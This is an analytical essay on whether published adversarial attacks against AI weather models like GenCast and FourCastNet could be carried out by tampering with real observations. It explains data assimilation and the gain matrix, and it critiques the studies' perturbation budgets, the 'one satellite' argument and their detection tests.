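# Whether pixel-space adversarial threat models are realistic for weather forecasting

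## How observations become the input of an AI weather model

An AI weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather using patterns learned from decades of past weather, whereas a conventional model solves the equations of atmospheric physics. Examples include GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, and the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and co-operating states. These models run in minutes and beat physics-based models on many measures, and weather services have begun to use them in daily operations.

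Since 2025, several research groups have shown that AI weather models are easy to mislead, at least in experiments. Very small changes to the numbers from which a forecast starts can make the model predict a storm that is not coming or miss one that is. Whether anyone could do this to a working weather service depends on where those numbers come from and who handles them before they reach the model.

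### From instruments to an analysis

ECMWF receives around 800 million observations every day and makes around 60 million of them available to its forecasting system, most from around 90 satellite instruments, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026). Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest. Satellites measure radiation at various wavelengths, not temperature or humidity directly, so the forecasting system has to calculate what radiation a given atmosphere would send up before it can compare that atmosphere with the satellite measurements.

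More than nine in ten of the incoming observations therefore drop out before they can affect anything. According to the volume on observations in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual of its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System, software converts formats, assigns each observation an expected error, applies blocklists and quality checks, and removes duplicates. It also thins the data, for reasons that have little to do with whether an observation is right. Using fewer observations can give a better result because neighbouring satellite measurements tend to share the same errors, and a system that treats them as independent gives them too much weight. *Observation errors* (Bormann, 2026) describes one common remedy, which is to keep a single observation from each box of a coarse grid.

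*Data assimilation* combines the remaining observations with an existing short forecast to produce the *analysis*, the best estimate of the global atmosphere at one time, on a regular grid. The forecast, called the *background*, starts from the previous analysis, and the new observations correct it. ECMWF does this in 12-hour windows. Observations from 09 to 21 UTC go into the midday analysis, and those from 21 to 09 UTC go into the midnight analysis.

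The analysis needs the background because there are too few observations to determine every value on the grid. *Building blocks of Data assimilation* (Fowler, 2026) puts the number of values a weather service must estimate at around 100 million. ECMWF's 60 million observations a day come to about 30 million per window, and they are unevenly spread. Where they are sparse, the analysis relies on the background, which carries forward information from earlier observations.

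How much an observation counts depends on the expected errors of the observation and the background. Suppose the background gives 10 °C at some grid point, a thermometer there reads 12 °C, and the true temperature, averaged over the area that the grid point represents, is 11.5 °C. The *innovation*, which is the observation minus the value that the background predicts for it, is +2 °C. The *observation error*, which is the observation minus the truth, is +0.5 °C, and the *background error*, which is the background minus the truth, is −1.5 °C.

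Nobody knows the true temperature, so the calculation uses the typical sizes of these errors, which meteorologists estimate from past data. If the two typical errors are equal, the analysis is halfway between the two values, at 11 °C. If the typical observation error is twice the background error, the observation gets only a fifth of the weight, because the weights depend on the squares of the errors, and the analysis is 10.4 °C. Even a good instrument can have a large observation error because, as Bormann's lecture explains, the term also covers the mismatch between a measurement at one point and a model value that represents a wide area. For example, an accurate thermometer in a sheltered valley may be a poor guide to the surrounding 20 kilometres.

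(A warning about vocabulary: Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, whose attack on GenCast is the most detailed to date, use "observation error" and "background error" for the distance of the estimated state from the observations and from the short forecast. Those are differences between known quantities, and they can be larger or smaller than the errors against the truth.)

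The example shows most of the difficulties of tampering with an observation. In the second case, raising the thermometer's reading by 1 °C raises the analysis by only 0.2 °C, and untampered observations nearby would usually shrink that further. The correction also spreads beyond the thermometer's location. Fowler shows that one pressure observation changes both pressure and wind in the surrounding area, so that the two remain in physical balance. A matrix called the *gain* determines this pattern. Whoever supplies the observation can strengthen, weaken or reverse the pattern, but cannot freely change its shape.

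### From the analysis to the AI model

The AI model runs only after all this. ECMWF (2025) put the AIFS into operation in February 2025 with the same starting conditions as its physics-based system, updated every six hours. The only extra step is transferring the analysis to the AIFS's coarser grid. The plans that ECMWF (2026) presented before the May 2026 upgrade kept this arrangement, with one operational analysis feeding both systems. A corrupted observation that got into the analysis would therefore reach the physics-based forecast too, although the two models might respond to it very differently.

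GenCast depends on conventional assimilation in the same way. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) divides forecasting into inferring the present state and projecting it forward, and its new method covers only the second step. It takes the present state from ERA5, ECMWF's archive of *reanalyses*, which are analyses computed retrospectively from historical observations. The paper also starts GraphCast from ERA5 when comparing the two models. With the same upgrade in May 2026, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models, so the AIFS is now the relevant AI model at ECMWF.

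GenCast takes as input two weather states, 12 hours apart. Each state consists of six surface variables, such as pressure at sea level and temperature at two metres, and six atmospheric variables, such as wind and humidity, at each of 13 heights. That makes 84 layers, although one of them, precipitation, is only an output. At GenCast's full resolution of a quarter of a degree, each layer has about a million points, so a state has about 87 million values. The model predicts the next state, then uses that prediction as input for the following step, and repeats this until the forecast covers 15 days.

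Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast at a coarser resolution of one degree, where a state has a little over 5 million values at 65,160 points. ECMWF now uses about 30 million observations in 12 hours, which is five or six for every value on that grid. At full resolution, there are about three values for every observation. Neither ratio measures how much influence an attacker would have, because each grid value blends the background with many observations, and each observation affects many grid values. An attacker who controls one per cent of the observations can therefore influence many grid values but, in the strict sense, controls none of them.

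### The threat model from image recognition

The attacks on weather models grew out of research on fooling image-recognition networks with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered very slightly to make a neural network get them wrong. For example, a network may label a photo of a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for a person to notice.

To a network, an image is a list of pixel values. From that list the network calculates a score for each possible label. Anyone who has the network's weights (the numbers that training has set) can also calculate the *gradient*, which gives, for every pixel, how much the error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker nudges each pixel in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradient for the new image, nudges again, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond a fixed limit.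 In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where x is the image, f the network, y the correct label and L a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The limit ε is the *perturbation budget*. An attack that relies on full knowledge of the model's architecture and weights is a *white-box attack*.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them and they all push the score in the same direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If each change shifts the score by 0.0001, together they shift it by 15, to a first approximation, which is easily enough to change the label. Random noise of the same size would shift the score by about 0.04, because most of the changes would cancel out. A network can therefore classify images correctly despite ordinary noise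 and still fail against an adversarial perturbation no larger than that noise.

A *threat model* describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the *pixel-space threat model*, the attacker can change every value of the input by a small bounded amount. This is often a reasonable assumption for images, because a person who uploads a picture to a website has the file and can set each pixel to any value.

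The same idea applies to weather, with the grid in place of the image and a temperature or wind speed at one point in place of the pixel. Instead of a wrong label, the attacker might want a forecast of high wind over London in two days' time. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) takes the simplest approach and adds a perturbation to the whole array of starting values. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing attack methods and controls how much of the perturbation goes into different spatial and temporal components, so that the altered input stays close to the original. Imgrund and colleagues perturb both of GenCast's input states. Their budget differs slightly from the one above, because it requires the changes to each variable to average zero and their standard deviation over the grid to stay below a limit. This limits the typical change, but individual points may change by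 more.

A small change can alter a forecast without being adversarial in this sense. The real atmosphere is itself sensitive to its starting state, which is why forecasts become less certain with time. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for physically plausible variations of the atmosphere that would change the rain, and usefully distinguishes them from adversarial perturbations, which exploit quirks of the model.

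### Who could change what

In weather forecasting, nobody in the observing network has the equivalent of the picture file, because the grid does not exist until a forecasting centre computes it. It therefore matters a great deal which point in the chain an attacker has reached.

An attacker might control some of the observations. This could be a satellite operator acting on a government's orders, or an outsider who has broken into the operator's systems. The altered observations must still pass the screening. The assimilation then weighs them against other observations and the background, and the gain determines how their effect spreads over the grid, so the attacker can change the assimilation's output only indirectly.

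Another attacker might control the finished analysis. This is plausible because the analysis is sent to outside users. ECMWF delivers its midnight analysis to subscribers' servers at 05:40 UTC, and a company that runs its own copy of an AI model needs a feed like this to start its forecasts. Someone able to alter the files between the assimilation and the model could change every value independently, so the pixel-space threat model describes this attacker correctly.

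The last possibility is that the attacker controls the published forecast. Imgrund and colleagues note that some earlier work on attacks against renewable-energy planning assumed that the attacker could alter a forecasting system's output directly. Such an attacker does not need gradients or small perturbations, because they can write in whatever weather they want. Making the AI model more robust would not help against them.

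Most published attacks on AI weather models compute perturbations as if the attacker controlled the finished analysis, although the concern behind them is that someone could tamper with observations. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could alter observations only before assimilation, but argue that their perturbation budget is small enough to be a conservative stand-in for the influence of one satellite. This is a serious argument about the size of the changes, but it doesn't address their pattern. The pattern may be what matters, because adversarial examples depend heavily on coordinated changes.

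A change to the analysis is *reachable* if an attacker could produce it by altering the observations they control. A model that withstood all changes to the analysis within a given budget would also withstand the reachable ones within that budget. But experiments have found that models are vulnerable to changes in the analysis, and a harmful change may not be reachable. The remaining question is when a successful attack on the finished analysis shows that someone who controls only some of the observations could do the same.

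## What published attacks assume and what they achieved

Imgrund and colleagues make the fullest case that tampered observations could corrupt an AI weather model's forecasts. They presented their attack on GenCast at a computer-security conference in October 2025. The results are impressive, but the argument that one satellite could cause such changes is weaker, and at least two later papers misdescribe what the attack does.

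### The attack on GenCast

The attacker in these experiments knows GenCast's architecture and weights, which are public, and picks a place, a time and a weather variable. To fake a gale over London, for instance, the attacker would try to raise the lowest wind speed the model predicts anywhere in a box around the city. The attacker can change every value in both of GenCast's input states, which together hold more than 10 million numbers at one-degree resolution. Under the budget described earlier, the changes to each variable must have zero mean and a standard deviation below ε.

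GenCast is harder to attack than an image classifier because it is a *diffusion model*. It produces each 12-hour step by refining random noise in 40 rounds. Calculating a gradient through all those rounds takes too much computing power, and a perturbation that works for one draw of the noise may fail for the next. Imgrund and colleagues instead computed approximate forecasts with only two rounds per step, and drew fresh noise for each of the 50 updates to the perturbation. With a cruder approximation, the attack shifted wind by only 59 per cent as much and rain by only 34 per cent as much.

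The evaluation used 100 sites chosen at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas, each with a random target time in 2022. The attack perturbed starting states from ERA5 two days before the target time, and the outcome was the median of five GenCast forecasts.

A forecast counted as extreme if it differed from the normal value for that place and date by more than a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by finding the largest difference in each year at each grid point, taking the 99th percentile of these values, and averaging the result over all grid points. The threshold was therefore the same number of degrees in Ho Chi Minh City and Leipzig, although temperatures vary far more in Leipzig.

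Imgrund and colleagues express the size of a perturbation as a percentage "increase in noise", and they tested levels from 0.02 to 0.25 per cent. The meaning of this percentage is less clear than it looks, as the arithmetic below shows. On average, it took a level of about 0.08 per cent to push wind or temperature past the threshold, and less than 0.05 per cent for rain. At 0.25 per cent, the highest level they allowed, the attack on average added 30.7 metres per second to the wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature, or 221 millimetres to the rain over 12 hours. Cities farther from the equator required somewhat larger perturbations, possibly because the points of a latitude-longitude grid are closer together near the poles.

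The attack seems to have exploited a weakness in the model, because the atmosphere's own sensitivity can hardly explain changes like these. Every real analysis contains errors larger than these perturbations, yet two-day temperature forecasts are not routinely wrong by 25 degrees.

It also did much better than AdvDM and DP-Attacker, two older methods that the researchers adapted for comparison. AdvDM was developed to stop image generators from imitating artists' work, and DP-Attacker targets models that control robots. Neither reached the threshold for wind or rain at the 0.25 per cent level, and only DP-Attacker reached it for temperature.

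The researchers then tried to hide or move three real disasters in forecasts, using perturbations of up to 0.25 per cent two and a half days before each event peaked. GenCast correctly predicted the heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. After the attack, the rain disappeared from the forecast for the target region. The intermediate steps of the altered forecast were believable, showing the storm raining itself out over the ocean and weakening before landfall.

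Imgrund and colleagues tried to remove the 2006 European heat wave from the forecast for only the eastern part of the affected area. The heat also vanished from neighbouring areas, and the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. A forecaster who saw that in the middle of a record heat wave would probably question it. The overshoot was partly due to the method, which pushed the temperature as low as it could, and they suggest that aiming for a particular temperature would avoid it.

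An attack on a forecast of 2005's Hurricane Katrina lowered the predicted wind at the real landfall near New Orleans and raised it at another location. The storm's predicted track moved to that location. The track follows the lowest sea-level pressure, which the attack had not targeted, so the model had moved the storm and not just the wind.

GraphCast has the same weakness as GenCast. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, attacked its operational version at the full resolution of a quarter of a degree and could control the tracks of tropical cyclones, so the coarse grid does not explain the weakness. They wanted to generate realistic synthetic storms for study, not to show a security hole, but standard attacks produced unrealistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces) and made the storms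 more blurred. Amphan's believable end may therefore not be typical, at least at high resolution. This might not matter to an attacker, since a warning centre could act on a wrong track even if the storm looks a little smooth.

### Attacks that restrict what the attacker may change

Two other studies restrict the attacker more tightly in some respects. *Forecasting Fails* uses ERA5 data from 2018 to attack FourCastNet, a global model that takes 20 weather variables as input. The first attack is unrestricted and makes the model's forecast for the next day resemble a target five days ahead. The paper concedes that this is impractical, because a meteorologist could easily spot the altered data, and then tests two more limited attacks. One changes only the temperature two metres above the ground, and the other changes that temperature only within a block of 200 by 300 grid points over South America.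 Both penalise rough-looking fields and values outside the range of a five-day forecast.

The temperature-only attack changed the forecast about as much as the unrestricted one. The South American attack was less successful. It disturbed temperatures in the region but did not reproduce the target pattern, possibly because the model mixes information from different places as it runs, which dilutes local changes.

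The paper describes these perturbations as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. Measured over the whole input, the temperature-only perturbation is 0.565 times as large as the noise, and the South American one 0.105 times. But the noise covers all 20 variables, while the attacks change one, so the comparison averages the change over many values that stayed the same. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, presumably in standardised units (in which each variable's own standard deviation is 1). On that basis, the typical change to a temperature that the attack does alter is

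0.3 × 0.565 × √20 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations.

In the ERA5 statistics that Deng and colleagues report, two-metre temperature has a global standard deviation of about 21 °C, so this would be a change of about 16 °C. The same calculation for the 60,000 points in South America gives about 12 °C. If these figures are right, the changes are much larger than measurement noise, however smooth the altered temperatures look on a map.

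Perturbing only temperature does not make the attack more realistic. It restricts the attacker, but not in the way a forecasting centre would, because data assimilation usually spreads a correction in one variable to related variables.

FABLE, the method Deng and colleagues propose in the other study, uses a *wavelet transform*, which rewrites a map as averages of neighbouring cells plus the differences between those cells. FABLE leaves the averages alone and changes the differences, especially the finest ones, so the broad weather pattern stays intact. But this approach may poorly suit an attacker who tampers with observations, because assimilation tends to spread corrections smoothly over wide areas.

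The first test of the attack used CLCRN, a regional model that covers North America with 1,320 grid cells and predicts either temperature or precipitation from maps of the previous 12 days. The goal for temperature was to shift the forecast for a chosen city by 9 to 10 °C. Another test used a version of FourCastNet adapted to a very coarse global grid of 2,048 cells, also with one variable at a time. This version differs greatly from the full model, which takes all its variables together from a single moment as input.

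No input value could change by more than 2.5 standard deviations. For global temperature, this limit would allow a change of over 50 °C in a single cell, but the average change was under 0.2 °C.

FABLE's results were mixed. On North American temperature, it hit its targets almost as well as the best competing method and disturbed the rest of the forecast about half as much. On global temperature, a simpler method called ALA, which follows the gradient without wavelets, came closer to the target and disturbed the rest of the forecast less, but it needed larger changes to the input. On North American precipitation, FABLE missed its targets by slightly more than an attack that tried random noise and kept the best result, but it was far stealthier because the noise severely disrupted the rest of the forecast. Even the best method in this precipitation test beat random noise by only about a tenth,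 whereas rain was the easiest of the three variables to manipulate in GenCast. How easily an attack can make a model forecast false rain evidently depends a lot on the model and the target.

| Study | Model and grid | What the attacker may change | Limit on the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | GenCast, 65,160 points worldwide | Every input variable at every point, in two states | Zero mean and a limited standard deviation for each variable |
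| *Forecasting Fails*, unrestricted | FourCastNet, about 1 million points worldwide | All 20 variables at every point | None |
| *Forecasting Fails*, one variable | FourCastNet, same grid | Temperature at two metres, at every point | Penalties for roughness and out-of-range values |
| *Forecasting Fails*, one region | FourCastNet, same grid | Temperature at two metres, at 60,000 points | Penalties for roughness and out-of-range values |
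| Deng and colleagues, regional | CLCRN, 1,320 cells in North America | Temperature or precipitation in every cell, in 12 daily maps | At most 2.5 standard deviations per value, with penalties on wavelet components |
| Deng and colleagues, global | Adapted FourCastNet, 2,048 cells | Temperature or solar radiation in every cell, in 12 six-hourly maps | At most 2.5 standard deviations per value, with penalties on wavelet components |

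In every row, the attacker changes values on a grid, not observations. Deng and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and say they are not targeting any operational forecasting system. *Forecasting Fails*, however, presents its attack as a threat to data collection, citing a 2014 breach at the US weather agency NOAA that temporarily disrupted satellite images. The breach shows that attackers can get into a weather agency's systems, but disrupting data is much easier than replacing it with precisely calculated false values.

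### What "0.1 per cent of the measurements" means

Imgrund and colleagues first posted their GenCast paper in April 2025, and its abstract has described the attack ever since as changing "less than 0.1 % of the measurements". Most readers would take this to mean that the attacker alters only one measurement in a thousand, which would be about 5,000 values per state on the one-degree grid.

The abstract seems to describe an attack that changes a few values and leaves the rest alone, but the attack in the experiments changes every value very slightly. The percentage is the "increase in noise" from the results above, so it measures how large the changes are compared with natural errors, not how many values change. Under the stated threat model, an attacker "can modify only a small fraction of the values at each node", but the optimisation contains no such limit.

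These abilities are very different, because an attacker who could alter only one value in a thousand would lose nearly all of the small, coordinated changes that adversarial perturbations depend on. Such an attack might still succeed with larger changes, but these experiments did not test that.

The misunderstanding has already spread to people who advise on the security of weather services. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) write that the attack "only needs access to very few measurements" in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Union's Destination Earth programme that ECMWF staff reviewed. They add, correctly, that nobody has seen such an attack outside theoretical settings. Deng and colleagues make a different mistake by grouping the attack with methods that confine the perturbation to a patch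 of the map. The target in the GenCast experiments is a small region, but the perturbation covers the globe.

### The one-satellite argument

One satellite might be able to produce the perturbation. A satellite in polar orbit scans nearly the whole Earth every 12 hours, so an attacker who controlled one could have some influence almost everywhere. Imgrund and colleagues estimate this influence by reasoning that about 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analysis, so the average satellite accounts for about 1 per cent of the total observation error. Observation error is usually larger than background error, so 1 per cent of the background error should be a safe underestimate. They reduce this to 0.25 per cent to allow for a satellite with less influence than average.

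The number of satellites is the smallest of the problems. It comes from the documentation for ERA5, a dataset that covers many decades, so it may include satellites that no longer work. If so, each working satellite has a larger share, which strengthens the argument.

Dividing the error equally is harder to justify, because the budget applies separately to every variable, from sea-level pressure to humidity high in the atmosphere. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can determine a single satellite's contribution precisely, and a cautious average would be sensible if only one number were needed. But a real satellite carries instruments that are sensitive to some of these variables and barely respond to others, so it might have far more than the average influence on humidity and next to none on surface pressure. The attack on GenCast can use the full allowance in every variable at once.

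The argument also relies on equating a satellite's share of the error with its share of the influence on the analysis. Assimilation gives less weight to observations with larger expected errors, as in the thermometer example, so a satellite that accounts for 1 per cent of the error could have much more or much less than 1 per cent of the influence. Measuring that influence would require running the satellite's altered data through an assimilation system, which these experiments did not include.

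To estimate the background error, which sets the limit on the perturbation, the researchers ran GenCast forward by one 12-hour step and compared the result with ERA5. They averaged the variance over the whole globe, so the limit is the same over Europe, where observations are plentiful, as over the remote Southern Ocean, where they are sparse. Because the limit applies to the standard deviation over the grid, an attacker could also concentrate the changes. A perturbation confined to 1 per cent of the grid points could be ten times as large there as one spread evenly over the grid and still meet the limit.

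Imgrund and colleagues argue that their attack respects real-world constraints because the attacker only adds noise, the bound on that noise is conservative, and a statistical test given unrealistic advantages still fails to detect it. They also expect future AI models to read observations directly, which would let an attacker calculate changes to the observations themselves.

The argument about size has some merit. A satellite operator who falsified everything the satellite sent could plausibly disturb the analysis by a small fraction of its usual error, and the budget may well be too low for some satellites. But saying that the attack "only adds noise" understates what it requires. In the slides for their talk, Imgrund and colleagues write the attack as a random term with a small variance, added to the natural noise. The perturbations that succeeded against GenCast are not random, because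 they were produced by 50 rounds of optimisation, so the earlier objection about their pattern still applies.

Imgrund and colleagues write on their conference poster that "a single satellite can reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast", which goes further than their evidence. They showed that an attacker who can change values across the whole grid can control GenCast's forecasts of wind, temperature and rain about two days ahead, using changes roughly as large as they think one satellite could cause.

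### How large is 0.25 per cent?

Even the size of the perturbation is uncertain, because the paper's wording allows two interpretations that differ by a factor of 28. Imgrund and colleagues limit "the increase in noise" to 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the background error, σ. This could mean that the perturbation's own standard deviation, ε, is 0.25 per cent of σ (the narrow reading), or that the attack raises the standard deviation of the total noise by 0.25 per cent (the wide reading).

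The two differ so much because independent errors do not simply add up. They combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, whose long side is the total. If one short side is 1 and the other is 0.07, the long side is only about 1.0025. A perturbation of 7 per cent can thus hide behind an increase of a quarter of a per cent. In symbols:

narrow reading: ε = 0.0025σ, so the variance grows from σ² to 1.000006σ²

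wide reading: √(σ² + ε²) = 1.0025σ, so ε ≈ 0.071σ and the variance grows to 1.005σ²

If the background error for temperature were 1 °C, the typical change would be 0.0025 °C on the narrow reading and 0.07 °C on the wide one.

The researchers' detection test offers a way to tell which they meant. They imagine a defender who knows exactly how much natural noise to expect and checks whether an analysis contains more. The defender uses a *chi-square test* for variance, adding up the squared errors and flagging the analysis if the sum is higher than chance would plausibly make it. With n independent values, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/n), or about 0.063 per cent for 5 million values.

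| Published noise level | Reading | Perturbation relative to background error | Rise in variance | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (just above the average for rain) | Narrow | 0.05% | 0.00003% | 0.0004 |
| 0.05% | Wide | 3.2% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| 0.08% (average for wind and temperature) | Narrow | 0.08% | 0.00006% | 0.001 |
| 0.08% | Wide | 4.0% | 0.16% | 2.5 |
| 0.25% (maximum) | Narrow | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.01 |
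| 0.25% | Wide | 7.1% | 0.50% | 7.9 |

Imgrund and colleagues calculated each attack's chance of detection at the lowest noise level that produced an extreme forecast. For their own method, it was 3.07 per cent for wind, 2.96 per cent for temperature and 0.20 per cent for rain. For AdvDM, it was above 99.9 per cent for all three. For DP-Attacker, it was about 95 per cent for wind and rain, but 46 per cent for temperature.

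The narrow reading does not fit these numbers. On that reading, even the largest allowed perturbation raises the variance by only a hundredth of a standard error, so the test should raise an alarm just as often as it does without an attack, and equally often for all three variables. But it raised an alarm 15 times as often for wind as for rain. DP-Attacker's temperature result is also hard to explain on that reading, because the method needed less than the maximum level on average and the test still caught nearly half of its attacks.

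The pattern makes sense on the wide reading. Rain needs the least noise and is the hardest to detect, wind and temperature are about equal, and an attack that needs more than the 0.25 per cent level stands out by eight standard errors. Imgrund and colleagues have released their code, so checking how it converts the percentage into ε would settle which reading is correct. Until someone checks, the wide reading is more likely to be right, and it implies perturbations of about 3 to 7 per cent of the background error.

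That is still small, but it makes the budget much less cautious than it sounds. If 100 satellites contributed equally and independently to the noise, each would supply 1 per cent of the variance. On the wide reading, the maximum perturbation adds half of one satellite's share. On the narrow reading, it would add about 1/1,600 of that share, which would leave the researchers a large margin for error.

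The wide reading also makes the attack easier to detect than the published rates suggest. Those rates depend on how many false alarms the defender tolerates, which the paper does not report. A rate of about one false alarm in 100,000 checks would roughly reproduce the results in the paper's table. At two analyses a day, that is less than one false alarm per century. A defender who accepted one in 100 checks, or one every seven weeks, would catch more than half of the average wind and temperature attacks but fewer than a quarter of the rain attacks.

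All this assumes that the 5 million values are independent, but their errors are correlated. If the background is too warm at one grid point, it is probably too warm at the next one and at the height above. If the errors were equivalent to only 50,000 independent values, the standard error would be 0.63 per cent, and even a perturbation at the maximum level would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The natural noise also changes with the weather, and no defender knows its true size. Imgrund and colleagues are right that their hypothetical defender has advantages a real one would lack.

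In another respect, the imaginary defender is at a serious disadvantage. The test adds up the squared errors and ignores where they are, so it cannot distinguish a calculated pattern from random noise. Natural errors tend to be smooth, so a perturbation with a lot of fine detail could stand out clearly at small scales while hardly changing the total. The paper suggests looking for physical inconsistencies, since its attack does not require temperature, wind and pressure to fit together.

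Deng and colleagues tried three general-purpose anomaly detectors on FABLE's altered temperature maps. The first caught 7 per cent of them, the second 53 per cent and the third 95 per cent, although the third also raised about one false alarm for every two altered maps it caught. A weather service could not work with that many false alarms, but the difference in detection rates is a reason not to conclude from a single test that detection is hopeless.

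Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay the large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust their data sources. They consider it insufficient to check forecasts of extreme weather with a physics-based model, because a forecast from which an attacker has removed a storm would never trigger the check. That objection applies to a service that runs the physics-based model only when the AI model predicts extreme weather. ECMWF routinely runs both from the same analysis, so its forecasters can also compare them when the AI model predicts nothing unusual. A disagreement would not prove an attack, as the researchers point out, since the AI model may be more accurate that day, but it would give forecasters a reason to look at the observations.

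## How far an altered observation can move the analysis

The equations of data assimilation give a better estimate of an attacker's influence than dividing the total error equally among 100 satellites. One can use them to calculate how far a given falsification moves the analysis and which patterns of change no falsification could produce.

### One observation of one quantity

Take the temperature at one grid point and a single observation of it. The analysis is the background plus some fraction w of the innovation:

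analysis = background + w × (observation − background)

The error of the analysis is then (1 − w) times the background error plus w times the observation error. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the analysis error is

(1 − w)²σ_b² + w²σ_o²

where σ_b and σ_o are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the background and observation errors. If w is too small, the analysis wastes the observation, and if w is too large, it takes on too much of the observation's error. The variance is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

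w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

This rule gives the weights in the thermometer example. An attacker who raises the reading by some amount raises the analysis by w times that amount.

### The gain matrix

A real analysis estimates about 100 million values from about 30 million observations, so a matrix, the gain K, takes the place of the fraction w:

analysis = background + K(observations − H × background)

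K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹

The analysis, the background and the observations are now long lists of numbers. The other symbols are:

- H, the *observation operator*, which converts a state of the atmosphere into the values the instruments should report. For a thermometer it interpolates between grid points, and for a satellite it calculates radiation.
- B, the background-error covariance matrix, which has a row and a column for every grid value. The diagonal holds the expected variance of each value's error, and the other entries describe how errors in two different values tend to go together.
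- R, the corresponding matrix for the observation errors.
- ᵀ, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹, which marks its inverse.

The formula for K comes from the same kind of compromise as the formula for w. As Goux, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *On the impact of observation error correlations in data assimilation*, set out, the analysis is the state x that minimises

J(x) = ½(x − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_b) + ½(y − Hx)ᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx)

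where x_b is the background and y the observations. The first term penalises departures from the background, the second penalises departures from the observations, and the expected errors determine how severe each penalty is. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

(B⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H)(x − x_b) = HᵀR⁻¹(y − Hx_b)

Setting x − x_b = K(y − Hx_b) solves this equation, because (B⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H)BHᵀ and HᵀR⁻¹(HBHᵀ + R) both equal Hᵀ + HᵀR⁻¹HBHᵀ.

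The inverse matrix in K acts first, scaling down each innovation according to its expected size and how much it duplicates other innovations. BHᵀ then spreads the result over the grid according to the correlations between background errors. With one grid value and one direct observation of it, K equals w.

No forecasting centre writes K out, since it would have about 3,000 trillion entries. ECMWF instead minimises J step by step, using *4D-Var* (four-dimensional variational assimilation). *Low-rank Approximations for Computing Observation Impact in 4D-Var Data Assimilation* (2013) calculates the effect of a small change in the observations without writing out K. It does this, to a first approximation, by solving a system of linear equations built from the second derivatives of J.

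### The effect of a falsification

Suppose an attacker alters some of the observations and leaves the rest alone. Let d be the list of alterations, and let K_S hold the columns of K that belong to the altered observations. Subtracting the original analysis from the tampered one gives

change in the analysis = K_S d

The background and the genuine observations affect the change in the analysis only through K, which depends on where the observations are and how large their errors are expected to be, but not on the values they report. *Assessing the influence of observations in ensemble-based data assimilation systems* (Hu, Dance and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about an observation's theoretical influence on a single analysis, and adds that the observation's value can affect the weights in later analyses. The formula also assumes that the altered values pass the quality checks.

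Each column of K is in effect a map of how the analysis changes when one observation rises by one unit. Meteorologists use these columns to find out what each observation contributed to a real analysis. Hu, Dance and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations*, and caution that an observation's contribution differs from the effect it would have if the system assimilated nothing else. Fowler's single pressure observation, which changed pressure and wind over a wide area, was assimilated alone. The same observation would usually change the analysis less if many nearby observations were assimilated with it.

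### Redundancy

The simplest way to see what neighbours do is to suppose that n equally good instruments, with independent errors, measure the same temperature. The best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its error variance, so each observation gets a weight of

1 / (n + σ_o²/σ_b²)

If the observation and background errors are equal, changing the reading of one of n instruments moves the analysis by 1/(n + 1) times the change. An attacker who controls k of the instruments and changes all their readings by the same amount moves the analysis by k/(n + 1) times that amount.

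| Instruments measuring the temperature | Instruments the attacker controls | Change in the analysis if each reads 2 °C too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 °C |
| 10 | 1 | 0.18 °C |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 °C |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 °C |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 °C |
| 100 | 10 | 0.20 °C |

With many observations, the attacker's influence is roughly proportional to the share they control. They can make up for a small share by falsifying readings more, but an attacker who controls one instrument in ten must falsify its reading by 11 °C to move the analysis by 1 °C, and a quality check would probably reject that reading.

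The one-satellite argument depends on how the GenCast paper's maximum perturbation is read. Suppose that one satellite supplies one of 100 equally good observations of some quantity, and that the observation and background errors are equal. On the narrow reading, the maximum is 0.25 per cent of the background error, and an attacker could shift the analysis that far by falsifying the observation by only a quarter of its typical error. On the wide reading, which is more likely to be right, the maximum is about 7 per cent of the background error, and the falsification would have to be about seven times the typical error. The average successful attack would need three to four times the typical error. The maximum is therefore very cautious on the narrow reading, but on the wide one the satellite would have to send data that look distinctly odd. A satellite with more than an average share of the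 influence on the analysis would need a smaller falsification.

### How many patterns an attacker can produce

An observation at one place can also change the analysis at another. Cardinali, Pezzulli and Andersson (2004), in *Influence matrix diagnostic of a data assimilation system*, consider two places with one observation at each. All errors are equal in size, and the background errors at the two places have correlation α. Raising the first observation by one unit raises the analysis at the first place by (2 − α²)/(4 − α²) and at the second by α/(4 − α²).

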